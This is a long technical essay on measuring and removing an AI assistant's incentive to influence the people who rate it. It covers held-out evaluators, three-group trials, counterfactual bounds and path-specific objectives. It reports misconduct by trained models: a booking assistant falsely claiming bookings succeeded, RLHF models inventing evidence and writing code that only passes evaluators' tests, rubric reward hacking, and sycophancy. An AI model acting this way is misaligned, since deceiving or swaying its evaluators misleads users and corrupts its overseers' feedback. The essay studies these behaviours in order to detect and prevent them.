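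### Evaluators who have never met the agent

When the evaluators are people, the operator can recruit newcomers to score the trained assistant's replies. Their scores supply the scoring factor, averaged over the newcomers' conditions. If 20% of them are well disposed, like users of the default assistant, they will approve of 84% of the replies. But if they score assessments of other people's plans, the result is again the natural shifts reward.

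Newcomers may also differ from users who have had a month of plain assessments. If the newcomers are all neutral, they approve of 80% of the trained assistant's replies and 70% of the default assistant's, which suggests that better work raises approval by 10 points instead of 8. The operator can detect this problem by having newcomers score the default assistant's replies too, since comparable evaluators would approve of 76% of them.

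A difference in strictness is harmless if it is the same for all replies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this fact to detect reward hacking by a language model trained on another model's grades. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family both grade the model's responses. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its score curve by a constant, so only a change in the gap between the curves counts as evidence of hacking. The neutral newcomers' extra strictness varies with the assistant. They are 6 points stricter than default users about the default assistant's replies but only 4 points stricter about the trained assistant's, because goodwill adds approval only to unsound work.

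Evaluators also need the same information as the users they replace. Williams and Carroll trained a booking assistant whose booking attempts ran into an error. The simulated users couldn't see those attempts and tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A newcomer who could read the system's records would score these replies much lower, but the difference would come from the records, not from any change in the users. The operator should therefore show newcomers only what the user saw when estimating the counterfactual reward, and add the records when checking whether the assistant did its job.

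The choice of replies matters as much as the choice of evaluators. Williams and Carroll point out that a model in training usually has no information about the paid annotator who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A model that talks to users can tailor its replies to them. When only 2% of simulated users were vulnerable, the trained models scored no differently on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about two with vulnerable users, and even if newcomers rejected the replies in both, the newcomers' average approval would fall by at most two points. The operator would need a way to find the vulnerable users and send newcomers the replies those users received.

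### Users kept on the default policy

Users who stay with the default assistant supply the other factor of the formula, because their attitudes show how often each condition occurs under the default policy. If the operator switches some of them to the trained assistant and records their first scores, these scores supply both factors at once. Each user scores the trained assistant's work on their own business plan, with the goodwill they have after a month of default replies, so the operator doesn't need the cross-world assumption, as with edited replies.

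Internet companies already run experiments of this kind. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness", lasting changes in how readily people interact with the ads on its search page. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) explains the simplest form of the design, which uses three random groups of users and two periods. Applied to the assistant with month-long periods, this design would give these results.

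| Group | First month | Second month | Approval at the start of the second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Default assistant | Default assistant | 76% |
| Switched | Default assistant | Trained assistant | 84% |
| Treated | Trained assistant | Trained assistant | 92% |

The treated and switched groups use the same assistant at the same time and differ only in their earlier exposure, so the 8-point difference between them measures influence. The 8-point difference between the switched and control groups measures the change in the work.

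Untouched users are not always the better judges. Sadeghi and colleagues describe an experiment on Microsoft's news page in which a button for the Mail app replaced one for Outlook.com. Clicks rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe people clicked because they expected to reach Outlook.com, and they stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying users. For an assistant, the result may depend on what the operator asks users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people, in which relationship-seeking AI models became less appealing over four weeks while signs of attachment to them grew. Newly switched users might therefore rate such a model as more enjoyable than long-term users do, even though long-term users would be more reluctant to give it up.

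Each switched group is untouched only once, so an operator who wants monthly estimates for a year would need to set aside about a dozen groups at the start. Companies usually reserve the design for a few experiments where they already suspect that users' responses will change, according to Sadeghi and colleagues, who propose a less demanding method. It omits the switched group and compares the gap between treatment and control at different times. In the example, the gap is 8 points when the trained assistant first reaches its users and 16 a month later, so influence again accounts for 8 points.

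This method is more sensitive to seasonal changes in the effect of the treatment, though Sadeghi and colleagues consider serious bias from that source rare. A bigger problem for an assistant is that its developers may keep training it. If its work improves during the month, the improvement also widens the gap, and the method counts it as influence. The three-group design avoids this because the treated and switched groups always use the same version of the assistant.

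The comparison also goes wrong if some users stop giving feedback. Suppose half of the trained assistant's neutral users stop rating its replies. Well-disposed users then make up 75% of those who remain, approval rises to 95%, and influence seems to raise approval by 11 points. The operator should check whether the treated and switched groups still give feedback at the same rate.

### Spillover between users

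A user on the default policy is untouched only if the trained assistant doesn't affect the default assistant. Companies often train both versions of a system on data from all users, which breaks this condition. Brennan and Lin (2023) call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, and found it in a large experiment on a global recommendation system. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains how it arises when a new recommendation algorithm leads its users to engage more with recent content. Their clicks become training data for the old algorithm, which then changes too.

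In the same way, feedback from users who enjoy praise could teach the default assistant to praise. If this raised the share of well-disposed users in the control and switched groups from 20% to 30%, the switched group would approve of 86% of the trained assistant's replies, and the estimated effect of influence would be 6 points instead of 8. With complete spillover, all three groups would be equally well disposed and the estimated effect would be zero. The operator can prevent spillover by training each version only on its own users' data, but Brennan and Lin note that each version then has less data to learn from.

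### Outputs that persuade while being judged

The designs so far remove influence that came before the scoring, but not the effect of the reply being scored, which the example has assumed to be zero. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than others, in hypothetical scenarios and in live conversations. Suppose the trained assistant's first reply wins over half of the users whom a month of replies would win over. Then 40% of the switched group are well disposed by the time they score it, and the group approves 88% of the time instead of 84%. The operator would attribute 12 points to better work and only 4 to influence.

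An experiment with real evaluators shows how large such an error can be. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a model learns to maximise an automatic stand-in for human ratings. One task was to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answer. The researchers ran it with two reward models of their own, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. The other task was to write programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each program.

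The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, using 250 questions from each task. Evaluators had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training, and saw each question only once. The researchers compared the verdicts on answers with reference answers by readers who had no time limit, and the verdicts on programs with the results of a full set of tests for each program.

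| Task and training reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. An operator who assumed these evaluators had not been influenced would have attributed nearly all of the rise in approval to better work.

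Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. People judging answers used the full three minutes for both models, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models had become harder to check. They invented evidence more convincingly, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that failed the full set of tests but passed every one of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flaws in the training reward, rather than training itself, seem to be responsible.

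Not all of this is influence on the evaluator. A wrong program that passes an evaluator's tests, by luck or design, doesn't change the evaluator's standards, so the approval it earns belongs in the counterfactual reward. A persuasive argument, however, may make the evaluator less inclined to check the passage. Held-out scores can't separate the two effects. The operator could show some evaluators only the answer, as with the edited replies, but this would also remove any honest help the argument gives.

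### Comparisons from training and deployment

The most controlled comparison of training feedback with independent evaluation uses models for both. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to answer medical and science questions. Another model, the verifier, checked each answer against a list of criteria and rewarded the answer for each one it met. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same criteria, so only the judges differed. The panel agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with one another.

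The researchers calculated the share of the verifier's new credits, those given since the previous check 25 training steps earlier, that all three panel members rejected. With a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The verifier often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or merely addressed the right topic.

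These figures do not measure influence on the reward process, because training never changed the verifier. A frozen copy would still give the same answers high scores, and the operator would correctly conclude that the agent had gamed the verifier without tampering with it. The gap between the verifier and the panel shows that the counterfactual reward itself can be a poor measure of quality.

Independent judges can also share a fault if they follow the same instructions. With the stronger verifier in medicine, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims.

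Evidence from deployed assistants is less precise. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test in which a company randomly assigned users to one of three chatbots, each of which received at least a million prompts. The chatbots differed in whether their training gave no, moderate or heavy weight to a prediction of whether users would leave a "Love" reaction. Chatbots trained with more weight received more of these reactions, but the researchers read the replies and found that the most heavily optimised chatbot had started to end conversations unnecessarily. The test measured the same reaction that training had rewarded, so by itself it couldn't show whether the replies had improved.

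OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, OpenAI gave the updated model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results looked good, and so did those of its automated tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it.

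The user test compared the updated model and its users with the old model and its users, which corresponds to the 92% and the 76% in the example. The expert testers were closer to untouched evaluators, but they also knew OpenAI's written guidelines for the model's behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, so their doubts may reflect a stricter standard rather than the absence of influence. OpenAI reported no scores that could be used to check this. It has since said that it will block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user tests look good. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also promised changes to training techniques and to the model's standing instructions.

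Training on a reliable outside judge's verdicts gives the agent an incentive to learn what the judge misses. Williams and Carroll used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced harmful behaviour. In the booking task, however, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to catch. To keep some feedback held out, an operator has to reserve evaluators whose scores are never used in training.

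## What can be reported when the counterfactual reward is not identified?

If the data don't determine the counterfactual reward, an operator can report a range that must contain it. Alternatively, the operator can estimate a related quantity that the data do determine, which gives a single number but not for the reward originally in question.

### A range from separate experiments

In the two-model example, users withhold approval half of the time if the assessment would have been unsound after both actions, and always approve otherwise. The counterfactual reward of praise is therefore 1 − q/2, where q is the probability that S(0) and S(1) are both 0.

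Experiments show that S(0) is 0 in one third of cases and S(1) in two thirds. Cases where both are 0 can't outnumber the cases where S(0) is 0, so q is at most 1/3. The probability that at least one of them is 0 is 1/3 + 2/3 − q, which can't exceed 1, so q is at least 0. The same reasoning gives the Fréchet–Höffding bounds for any two events:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

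The counterfactual reward of praise therefore lies between 5/6 and 1. No narrower range would be correct, because one of the two models of Avin and colleagues gives 5/6 and the other gives 1. Plain assessment earns exactly 5/6, so the operator knows that praise does at least as well by this measure, but not whether it does better.

The width of the range depends on what the operator measures. Suppose the operator can set users' attitudes but never records soundness. One third of users would be neutral after a plain assessment, and two thirds of praised users approve when the operator makes them neutral. Both conditions hold for between 0 and 1/3 of users. The other two thirds of users would be well disposed after a plain assessment, and so certain to approve. The range is therefore 2/3 to 1, which means praise could now be worse than plain assessment.

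In the original example, a report can also give a range instead of making the cross-world assumption. Robins and colleagues give bounds that need only the part of the independence assumption that a four-arm trial can check. After a plain assessment, 80% of users are neutral, and neutral users approve of 50% of praised assessments, so the two occur together in 30% to 50% of cases. The other 20% of users are well disposed and always approve, so the counterfactual reward of praise is between 50% and 70%, compared with 76% for plain assessment. Praise is worse by 6 to 26 points however the two worlds are paired, so an operator choosing only between these actions doesn't need the untestable assumption.

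### Computing ranges for other graphs

Larger graphs require a computer. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, replace each background variable with a label that takes finitely many values. Each value specifies how every variable the label affects would respond to each combination of that variable's direct causes. In the two-model example, the label for soundness has four values: sound after both actions, only after plain assessment, only after praise, or after neither.

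Each experimental result gives an equation that the unknown label probabilities must satisfy. Here the probabilities of the first two labels add up to 2/3, and those of the first and third add up to 1/3. Since all four add up to 1, "both" and "neither" must have the same probability, which can be anything from 0 to 1/3. The counterfactual reward is a polynomial in the label probabilities, and the program finds its smallest and largest values subject to these equations.

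Zhang and colleagues proved that if the observed variables take finitely many values, a model with finite labels can reproduce all the counterfactual probabilities of any model with the same graph. The computed range is therefore as narrow as the graph and data allow.

The range of possible counterfactual rewards is hard to compute because of the number of labels involved. Lally and colleagues show that a sequential problem with n states and m actions needs n^(nm) labels for each step, which is 10^40 for ten states and four actions. Their formulas avoid searching over these labels in problems without hidden confounding. For general graphs, Zhang and colleagues approximate the range by sampling.

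### Narrower ranges from counterfactual data

The logged conversation discussed earlier had praise, an unsound assessment and a thumbs up. A trial shows that 40% of praised conversations fit this description, and that 20% of users would be well disposed after a plain assessment. If the auditor assumes nothing about how soundness and attitude are related, anywhere from none to all of those 20% could be among the 40%. The chance that this user would have approved without the praise is therefore between 0% and 50%.

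Suppose the operator also collects ratings of replies whose praise was deleted before users read them. In the original example, 20% of users approve of an unsound assessment after this edit, compared with 80% when they see the praise. At most 0.2/0.8 = 25% of the thumbs up for unsound, praised assessments would have been given without the praise, so the auditor knows that at least three quarters of them depended on it, but still can't tell which ones.

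Raghavan and Bareinboim derived bounds of this kind for an action and an outcome that share a hidden cause. They bound the probability that a different action would have led to another outcome, given the action and outcome that occurred. With logs alone, this probability could be anything from 0 to 1. A trial narrows the range, and counterfactual randomisation can narrow it further by showing how the other action works in cases that would naturally have received the original one. In a simulated speeding-ticket audit with three car colours, the trial's range and the range from counterfactual randomisation both contained the true value of 0.395, and the second range was significantly narrower.

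Their simulation of the addiction programme assigned a benefit to counselling for each type of participant, such as those who recover only with counselling. The average benefit of counselling everyone was between −1.3 and 1.6, so it could do harm or good. For participants the officer would have sent to counselling, the benefit was between −2.5 and −0.1, and for the others it was between 5.7 and 11.6. The best choice is therefore to counsel only the participants the officer would have left out.

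The improvement comes from considering the groups separately. Since the officer picks 85% of participants, the range for everyone is roughly the weighted average of the other two. With only two actions, logs and an ordinary trial would have been enough to find the separate ranges, by the same subtraction that gave the 77.5% earlier. Counterfactual data add information about this kind of question when there are three or more actions, as with the car colours.

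### Capping a hidden confounder

An operator who has only logs also has to allow for hidden confounding. A *sensitivity model* limits how strongly a hidden trait can influence which action a user received. In the widely used *marginal sensitivity model*, the odds of an action for users with a particular hidden trait differ from the odds for all users in the same context by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the earlier example, the odds of flattery were 4 to 1 for lenient users, 1 to 4 for strict users and 1 to 1 overall, so Γ is 4.

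The cap works by limiting how much the analyst can reweight the logs. To correct for the trait, each score after flattery should count in proportion to

P(flattery) / P(flattery | trait).

The analyst doesn't know this weight, but when the overall odds are even, it must lie between (1 + 1/Γ)/2 and (1 + Γ)/2, and the weights must average 1. The analyst finds the lowest possible approval by giving users who approved as little weight as these constraints allow, and the highest by giving them as much as possible.

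| Cap on the confounder | Approval after flattery | Approval after a plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | 78% | 42% |
| Γ = 2 | 67% to 84% | 32% to 57% |
| Γ = 4 | 49% to 86% | 26% to 64% |

The true figure is 60% for both kinds of reply. Both ranges contain it when Γ is 4 and miss it when Γ is 2. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises evaluators to trust an estimate if its range is narrow and collect more data if it is wide. This advice works only if the cap is high enough, since a cap that is too low also produces a narrow range.

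The operator can report the value of Γ at which a conclusion stops holding, known as its *design sensitivity*, instead of choosing one cap. Here that value is about 2.6, where the two ranges meet. The operator could report that flattery earns more approval unless a hidden trait changes the odds of receiving flattery by a factor of about 2.6 or more, and readers could judge whether such a trait is plausible.

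Other evidence can help to set the cap. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses random eligibility in a job-training study as an instrument, and picks the smallest cap at which the lower bound from the sensitivity model no longer exceeds the lower bound from the instrument. For the assistant, a small trial showing 60% approval after flattery would similarly rule out caps below 2.6. The true value is 4, so this method gives a minimum for the cap rather than an estimate of it.

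All these ranges are for ordinary approval. To get a range for the counterfactual reward, the operator must also allow for confounding in users' attitudes and for the unknown pairing of soundness and attitude, which usually widens the range.

### Longer conversations

Ranges tend to widen with every step. If an analyst knows only that each of ten steps has a probability between 80% and 100%, the probability of the whole sequence could be anywhere from 11% to 100%. Lally and colleagues warn that without extra assumptions, such as counterfactual stability, the range for even a single step often spans nearly 0% to 100%.

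A hidden trait that lasts throughout a conversation causes a further problem, which *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a simple model. In a version for the assistant, half of users approve of every conversation and half approve of none. The assistant flatters the first group in 55% of its replies and the second in 45%. A user flattered in all ten replies of a conversation has an 88% chance of belonging to the first group, and a user never flattered has a 12% chance. Constant flattery therefore seems to raise approval from 12% to 88%, although it has no effect. The distortion of the odds grows exponentially with the number of replies, and more data doesn't reduce it.

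Namkoong and colleagues get more useful ranges by assuming that the hidden factor affects only one decision, such as whether a doctor gives antibiotics to a sepsis patient on arrival. In a simulation, their method could identify the better of two treatment policies up to a design sensitivity of 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a cruder bound. Their Γ compares any two patients with the same record, so the lenient and strict users would have a Γ of 16 on this scale, not 4. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the ranges become uninformative at a Γ of about 1.5 when the hidden factor can affect every decision. The one-decision assumption might suit an assistant whose users choose a version at the start, provided the logged text determines every later reply.

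*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) obtains informative ranges even for interactions with no fixed end. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) explains that this depends on the hidden factor being drawn anew at each step, which keeps its effects on the agent's choices from accumulating. In one gridworld, a new policy was worth −0.36 without confounding, and the old one −0.50. A lower bound that assumed the factor was redrawn at each step was −0.41, which was enough to show that the new policy was better. The bound of Namkoong and colleagues, which allows the factor to persist, was −2.39, even though only the first decision was confounded.

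Feedback data will often need the more pessimistic bounds, because a user's leniency lasts across conversations, while an unusual mood might be gone by the next one. Bruns-Smith's ranges also widened with the horizon, even though the hidden factors were drawn anew at each step. Knowledge of how the system works can help. When Bruns-Smith also assumed that the hidden factor could change the odds of each next state by at most two times, the new gridworld policy stayed ahead at every Γ tested, up to 10. For an assistant, the equivalent would be a limit on how much a user's hidden traits can change what the user does next.

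### A randomly drawn evaluator

The *random-draw substitute* gives a single number, but for a different quantity from the counterfactual reward. It replaces the attitude a user would have had after a plain assessment with one drawn at random from the attitudes of all users who received plain assessments. The draw is independent of the case, so its average doesn't depend on how the two worlds are paired. In the two-model example, the substitute is 8/9, the same as the one-step formula gives.

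This falls between the two models' true values, 1 and 5/6, but it isn't an estimate of either, because it ignores how each user's assessment relates to that user's attitude. Substitutes of this kind, such as the natural shifts reward, are reasonable targets if the designer wants to know what a typical untouched user would think of the work.

The random-draw effect is less reliable as a measure of influence. *Recanting twins* (Vo, Williams and colleagues, 2024) points out that such effects can appear even when no individual is affected in that way. Suppose praise warms half of users, but these users still judge an assessment only by its soundness. The other half never warm to praise and also judge by soundness, but they would approve of anything if they were well disposed. Praise then wins no approval by changing attitudes. If half of praised assessments are sound, approval is 50% with or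 without the change in attitude. But randomly drawing attitudes from those found after praise would make half of the second group well disposed, raising average approval to 62.5%. The operator would wrongly attribute the extra 12.5 points to influence.

If the operator can identify the two groups beforehand, drawing attitudes within each group solves the problem. This isn't possible when the relevant difference, such as the soundness of an earlier assessment, results from the action. Vo and colleagues instead replace the recanting witness with a random draw, which they call a *recanting twin*. The user's attitude would respond to a randomly drawn plain assessment, while the score would still depend on the actual praised one. In the two-model example this also gives 8/9, but in general the resulting measures of influence are zero when no individual is affected. They don't recover the counterfactual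 reward when there is a recanting witness.

### Splitting the action into components

Robins and colleagues avoid cross-world questions by splitting an action into components that someone could vary separately, as with the nicotine-free cigarette mentioned earlier. The effects of these components are called *separable effects*.

In the original example, praise replaces some of the analysis. The operator could divide this action into the flattering words, which affect only the user's attitude, and the shorter analysis, which affects only soundness. The operator can then define a new action, a short analysis without praise. If the division is correct, the approval rate for this new action equals the counterfactual reward of praise.

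The one-step formula predicts 60% approval for the new action, and an ordinary trial can test this prediction without the operator having to set anyone's attitude directly. In the population where the counterfactual reward was really 50%, the trial would find 50% approval and reveal the hidden link between soundness and attitude, which no trial of the original two actions could detect.

The approach requires that the components exist and affect only what the operator thinks they affect. This might not hold if, for example, a short analysis irritates users or praise makes the assistant soften its criticism. Vo and colleagues note that if the components always occur together, the existing data can't separate their effects, so the analyst has to assume how the effect divides between them until someone runs a new trial.

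Splitting the action doesn't help in the two-model example, because praise affects the user's attitude only through the assessment. The operator would also have to split the assessment, by showing the user a separately generated plain assessment and basing the follow-up on the praised one. If each assessment used fresh random numbers, this experiment would again give 8/9, the value for the recanting twin.

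### Training and auditing against the lower bound

*A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2023) describes how earlier researchers trained policies on confounded data by maximising the lower bound on a policy's value. An operator could likewise maximise the lower bound on the counterfactual reward. For sequential problems, Lally and colleagues use *pessimistic value iteration*, which works backwards from the last step and at each step chooses the action with the best worst-case result.

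Training on the lower bound favours the default policy, whose counterfactual reward is just its ordinary reward and so can be identified exactly if the operator can run it. Suppose a more careful style raises the share of sound assessments from 70% to 75%. Because 20% of users would be well disposed by default, the careful style's counterfactual reward is between 75% and 95%, or 80% if soundness and attitude are independent. An agent trained on the lower bound would keep to the default, plain assessment, which earns 76%, and would probably give up 4 percentage points. Longer conversations would widen the ranges and make the agent reject more improvements.

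When the default also has a range, comparing lower bounds can reward the wrong behaviour. In the table for lenient and strict users, when Γ is 4, flattery has a lower bound of 49% and a plain reply, the default, has one of 26%. The agent would therefore learn to flatter, even though flattery doesn't change anyone's score. The operator could instead let the agent depart from the default only if an action's lower bound exceeds the default's upper bound. The agent would then give plain replies, because flattery's lower bound of 49% is below the plain reply's upper bound of 64%. But if Γ were set to 2, these bounds would be 67% and 57%, and the agent would still flatter. The rule therefore prevents this mistake only if Γ is set high enough, and when the ranges are wide, the agent will rarely depart from the default, even if the default is poor.

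Auditors can use the ranges without changing how the agent learns. Lally and colleagues search for the smallest set of changes to the logged actions that would have produced a required result in every model that fits the data. Such a set may not exist, especially if the ranges are wide, and it may include more changes than the true model requires. For thumbs up, the auditor can use the upper bound to decide which records to exclude from training. If the auditor removed every thumbs up for an unsound assessment after praise, users would have given up to a quarter of them anyway. If the auditor kept them all, at least three quarters of that training set would have depended on the praise.

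## Must the counterfactual be right for the agent to be safe?

An operator who can't determine the counterfactual reward may still be able to train an agent that has no reason to influence its evaluators. Suppose the operator scores every reply as if a fixed share of users were well disposed, whatever the assistant did. In the original example the correct share is 20%, but the operator might guess a different number.

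| Assumed share of well-disposed users | Score for praise | Score for plain assessment | Apparent gain from influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 70% | 40 points |
| 20% (correct) | 60% | 76% | 30 points |
| 60% | 80% | 88% | 10 points |

The last column is the 90% approval that praise really earns, minus the score praise gets under each guess. An agent trained on any of these guesses learns to give plain assessments, so a wrong guess does no harm in training. But an auditor who wants to know how much approval the assistant won by influence could get any answer from 10 to 40 points, depending on the guess.

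### Cutting the path to the reward

An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable helps it achieve its objective. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) proved that a causal graph allows this incentive only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action, through the variable, to the objective. In one of their examples, a system that selects social media posts to maximise clicks can gain by changing users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it for the clicks a model predicts from each user's original opinions. The posts still change opinions, but those changes no longer affect the reward.

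Farquhar and colleagues apply the same criterion to the path-specific objective. During training, the designer *imputes* the delicate state, which means filling in a value instead of using the one the agent brought about. If the imputed value doesn't depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, the chain is broken. The argument doesn't require the value to be accurate. This is why they can recommend approximations to an objective that experiments generally don't identify:

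- a *policy baseline*, which simulates how the delicate state would develop under a trusted default policy
- a *state baseline*, which assumes a rule for how it develops
- a *fixed state*, which keeps it at its initial value.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two heuristics.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests the path-specific objective in a game where the accuracy of the imputed value makes no difference. One player, who is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, either defends or retreats. The opponent sees this choice but not the player's strength, and attacks only players who retreat. The first player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for the action that suits its strength, which for a weak player is retreating. An ordinary agent always defends, even when weak, because bluffing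 earns a weak player 2 points and retreating earns only 1. Under the path-specific objective, the opponent's response no longer depends on the agent's choice. A weak agent then gains a point by retreating whether the designer imputes an attack or no attack, because the two rewards are added together.

The argument has two requirements that are easy to violate. First, the designer must impute the evaluator's condition everywhere it has an effect. The counterfactual reward function replaces that condition only in the scoring, so the assistant in the earlier two-turn conversation could still gain by winning users' trust and getting their accounts.

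Second, the imputed value must not come from data that the action has affected. Suppose the operator infers each user's default attitude from messages the user writes after the reply. The 60% of users whom praise wins over will write warmly, and the operator will count them as well disposed by default. Praise then scores 90% again, which restores the incentive. An estimate from earlier messages, or from other users, would avoid this.

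### The barging and recommender experiments

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can barge the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the way. The person's position is the delicate state, and the designer imputes that the person is still on the path. They also calculated an "oracle" return, which includes a penalty of 11 for barging and represents what the designer really wants.

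| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary return | Oracle return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The third agent sometimes barges by accident. It then takes the short path, because the designer imputes the person's new position when the agent makes its next decision. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable, since the harm is already done and the agent did not cause it on purpose.

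The imputed value matters here. If the designer imputed that the person was in the river from the start, the agent would expect a reward of 10 from the short path. It would have no reason to barge, but it would keep trying the blocked path and earn nothing.

Their second experiment used an existing simulation of content recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks learn to predict what users will click on. Users who get good recommendations visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful ones. This selection favours networks that make their users' tastes more predictable.

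To remove the incentive, the researchers scored each network as if users had preferences imputed by one of three rules. The fixed state used users' initial preferences, the policy baseline used those they would have developed under random recommendations, and the state baseline assumed that each user came to like their favourite topic slightly more at every step. The rules give different preferences, so they can't all be right. Yet across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline marginally ahead. None of them meaningfully reduced the accuracy of the recommendations.

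This supports the claim that removing the incentive can work even when the counterfactual value is wrong, but only under favourable conditions. The simulator stored every user's preferences and specified how they would change, so the researchers could calculate what would have happened under random recommendations. An operator with real users would have to estimate both the preferences and how they change. Preferences also continued to drift under all three rules, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

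### Side effects and stability

The drift continued because accurate recommendations repeatedly show users the same topics, which changes their tastes whether or not the network gains from the change. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state *stable* if actions that aren't aimed at influencing it are unlikely to do harm. A stable state can still be vulnerable to deliberate influence. Removing the control incentive makes an agent safe only if the state is stable. One harmful example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but stability is hard to prove. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face attempts at persuasion from many directions.

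The assistant's users may not be so robust. In the earlier case where praise did not harm the work, praise and plain assessment have the same counterfactual reward, so training would favour neither. An assistant that had learned to praise people in earlier training could keep doing so, and two thirds of its users would still end up well disposed. If praise happened to accompany better analysis, training would strengthen the habit.

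Sometimes an agent can't reach the best-scoring outcome without changing the evaluator. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who most wants to be a poet but would come to hate the life. An AI assistant that scores outcomes by his initial preferences should encourage him to become a poet, even though this will reverse those preferences. An assistant that uses the natural shifts reward should do the same, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition. In both cases, the assistant changes what he wants although it earns no reward for the change itself.

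### When one variable stands in for another

Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), argue that an agent may still behave as if it wanted to manipulate people. Their example is a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger opponent. The player loses, blames the opponent's weapon and buys the same one. The game sells two equally good weapons, a longsword and a much more expensive mace. Losing to a mace makes players overrate it, but also teaches them how to use one.

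Suppose the designer rewards the matching system for what players would buy if they still had their original opinion of the weapons. The system has data on players who kept that opinion and have some skill with a sword, and on players who have an inflated opinion of the mace and some skill with it. It has none on players who kept their original opinion and have skill with a mace, so the inflated opinion and the new skill explain the mace purchases equally well. If the system attributes the purchases to the opinion, the counterfactual reward works as intended. If it attributes them to the skill, it predicts that players would buy the mace even with their original opinion, and it continues to match them against opponents who use one.

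More varied data might include a few players with the missing combination, but those players could be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how well the weapons work and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of all players on this one person.

Carey and colleagues had already warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can be a proxy for another. In a reply to the post, their team agreed that an agent can influence a variable as a side effect, and said they now preferred the term "instrumental control incentive" to make the distinction clear. Armstrong answered that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to act as though it were specifically manipulating the variable.

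The objection shows that an unaffected imputed value is not enough, though it doesn't refute the graphical argument. The agent also has to know how people in the imputed condition would respond to its work, which requires overlap. In the game, the designer could teach some players to use the mace without first having them lose to it, then see what they buy.

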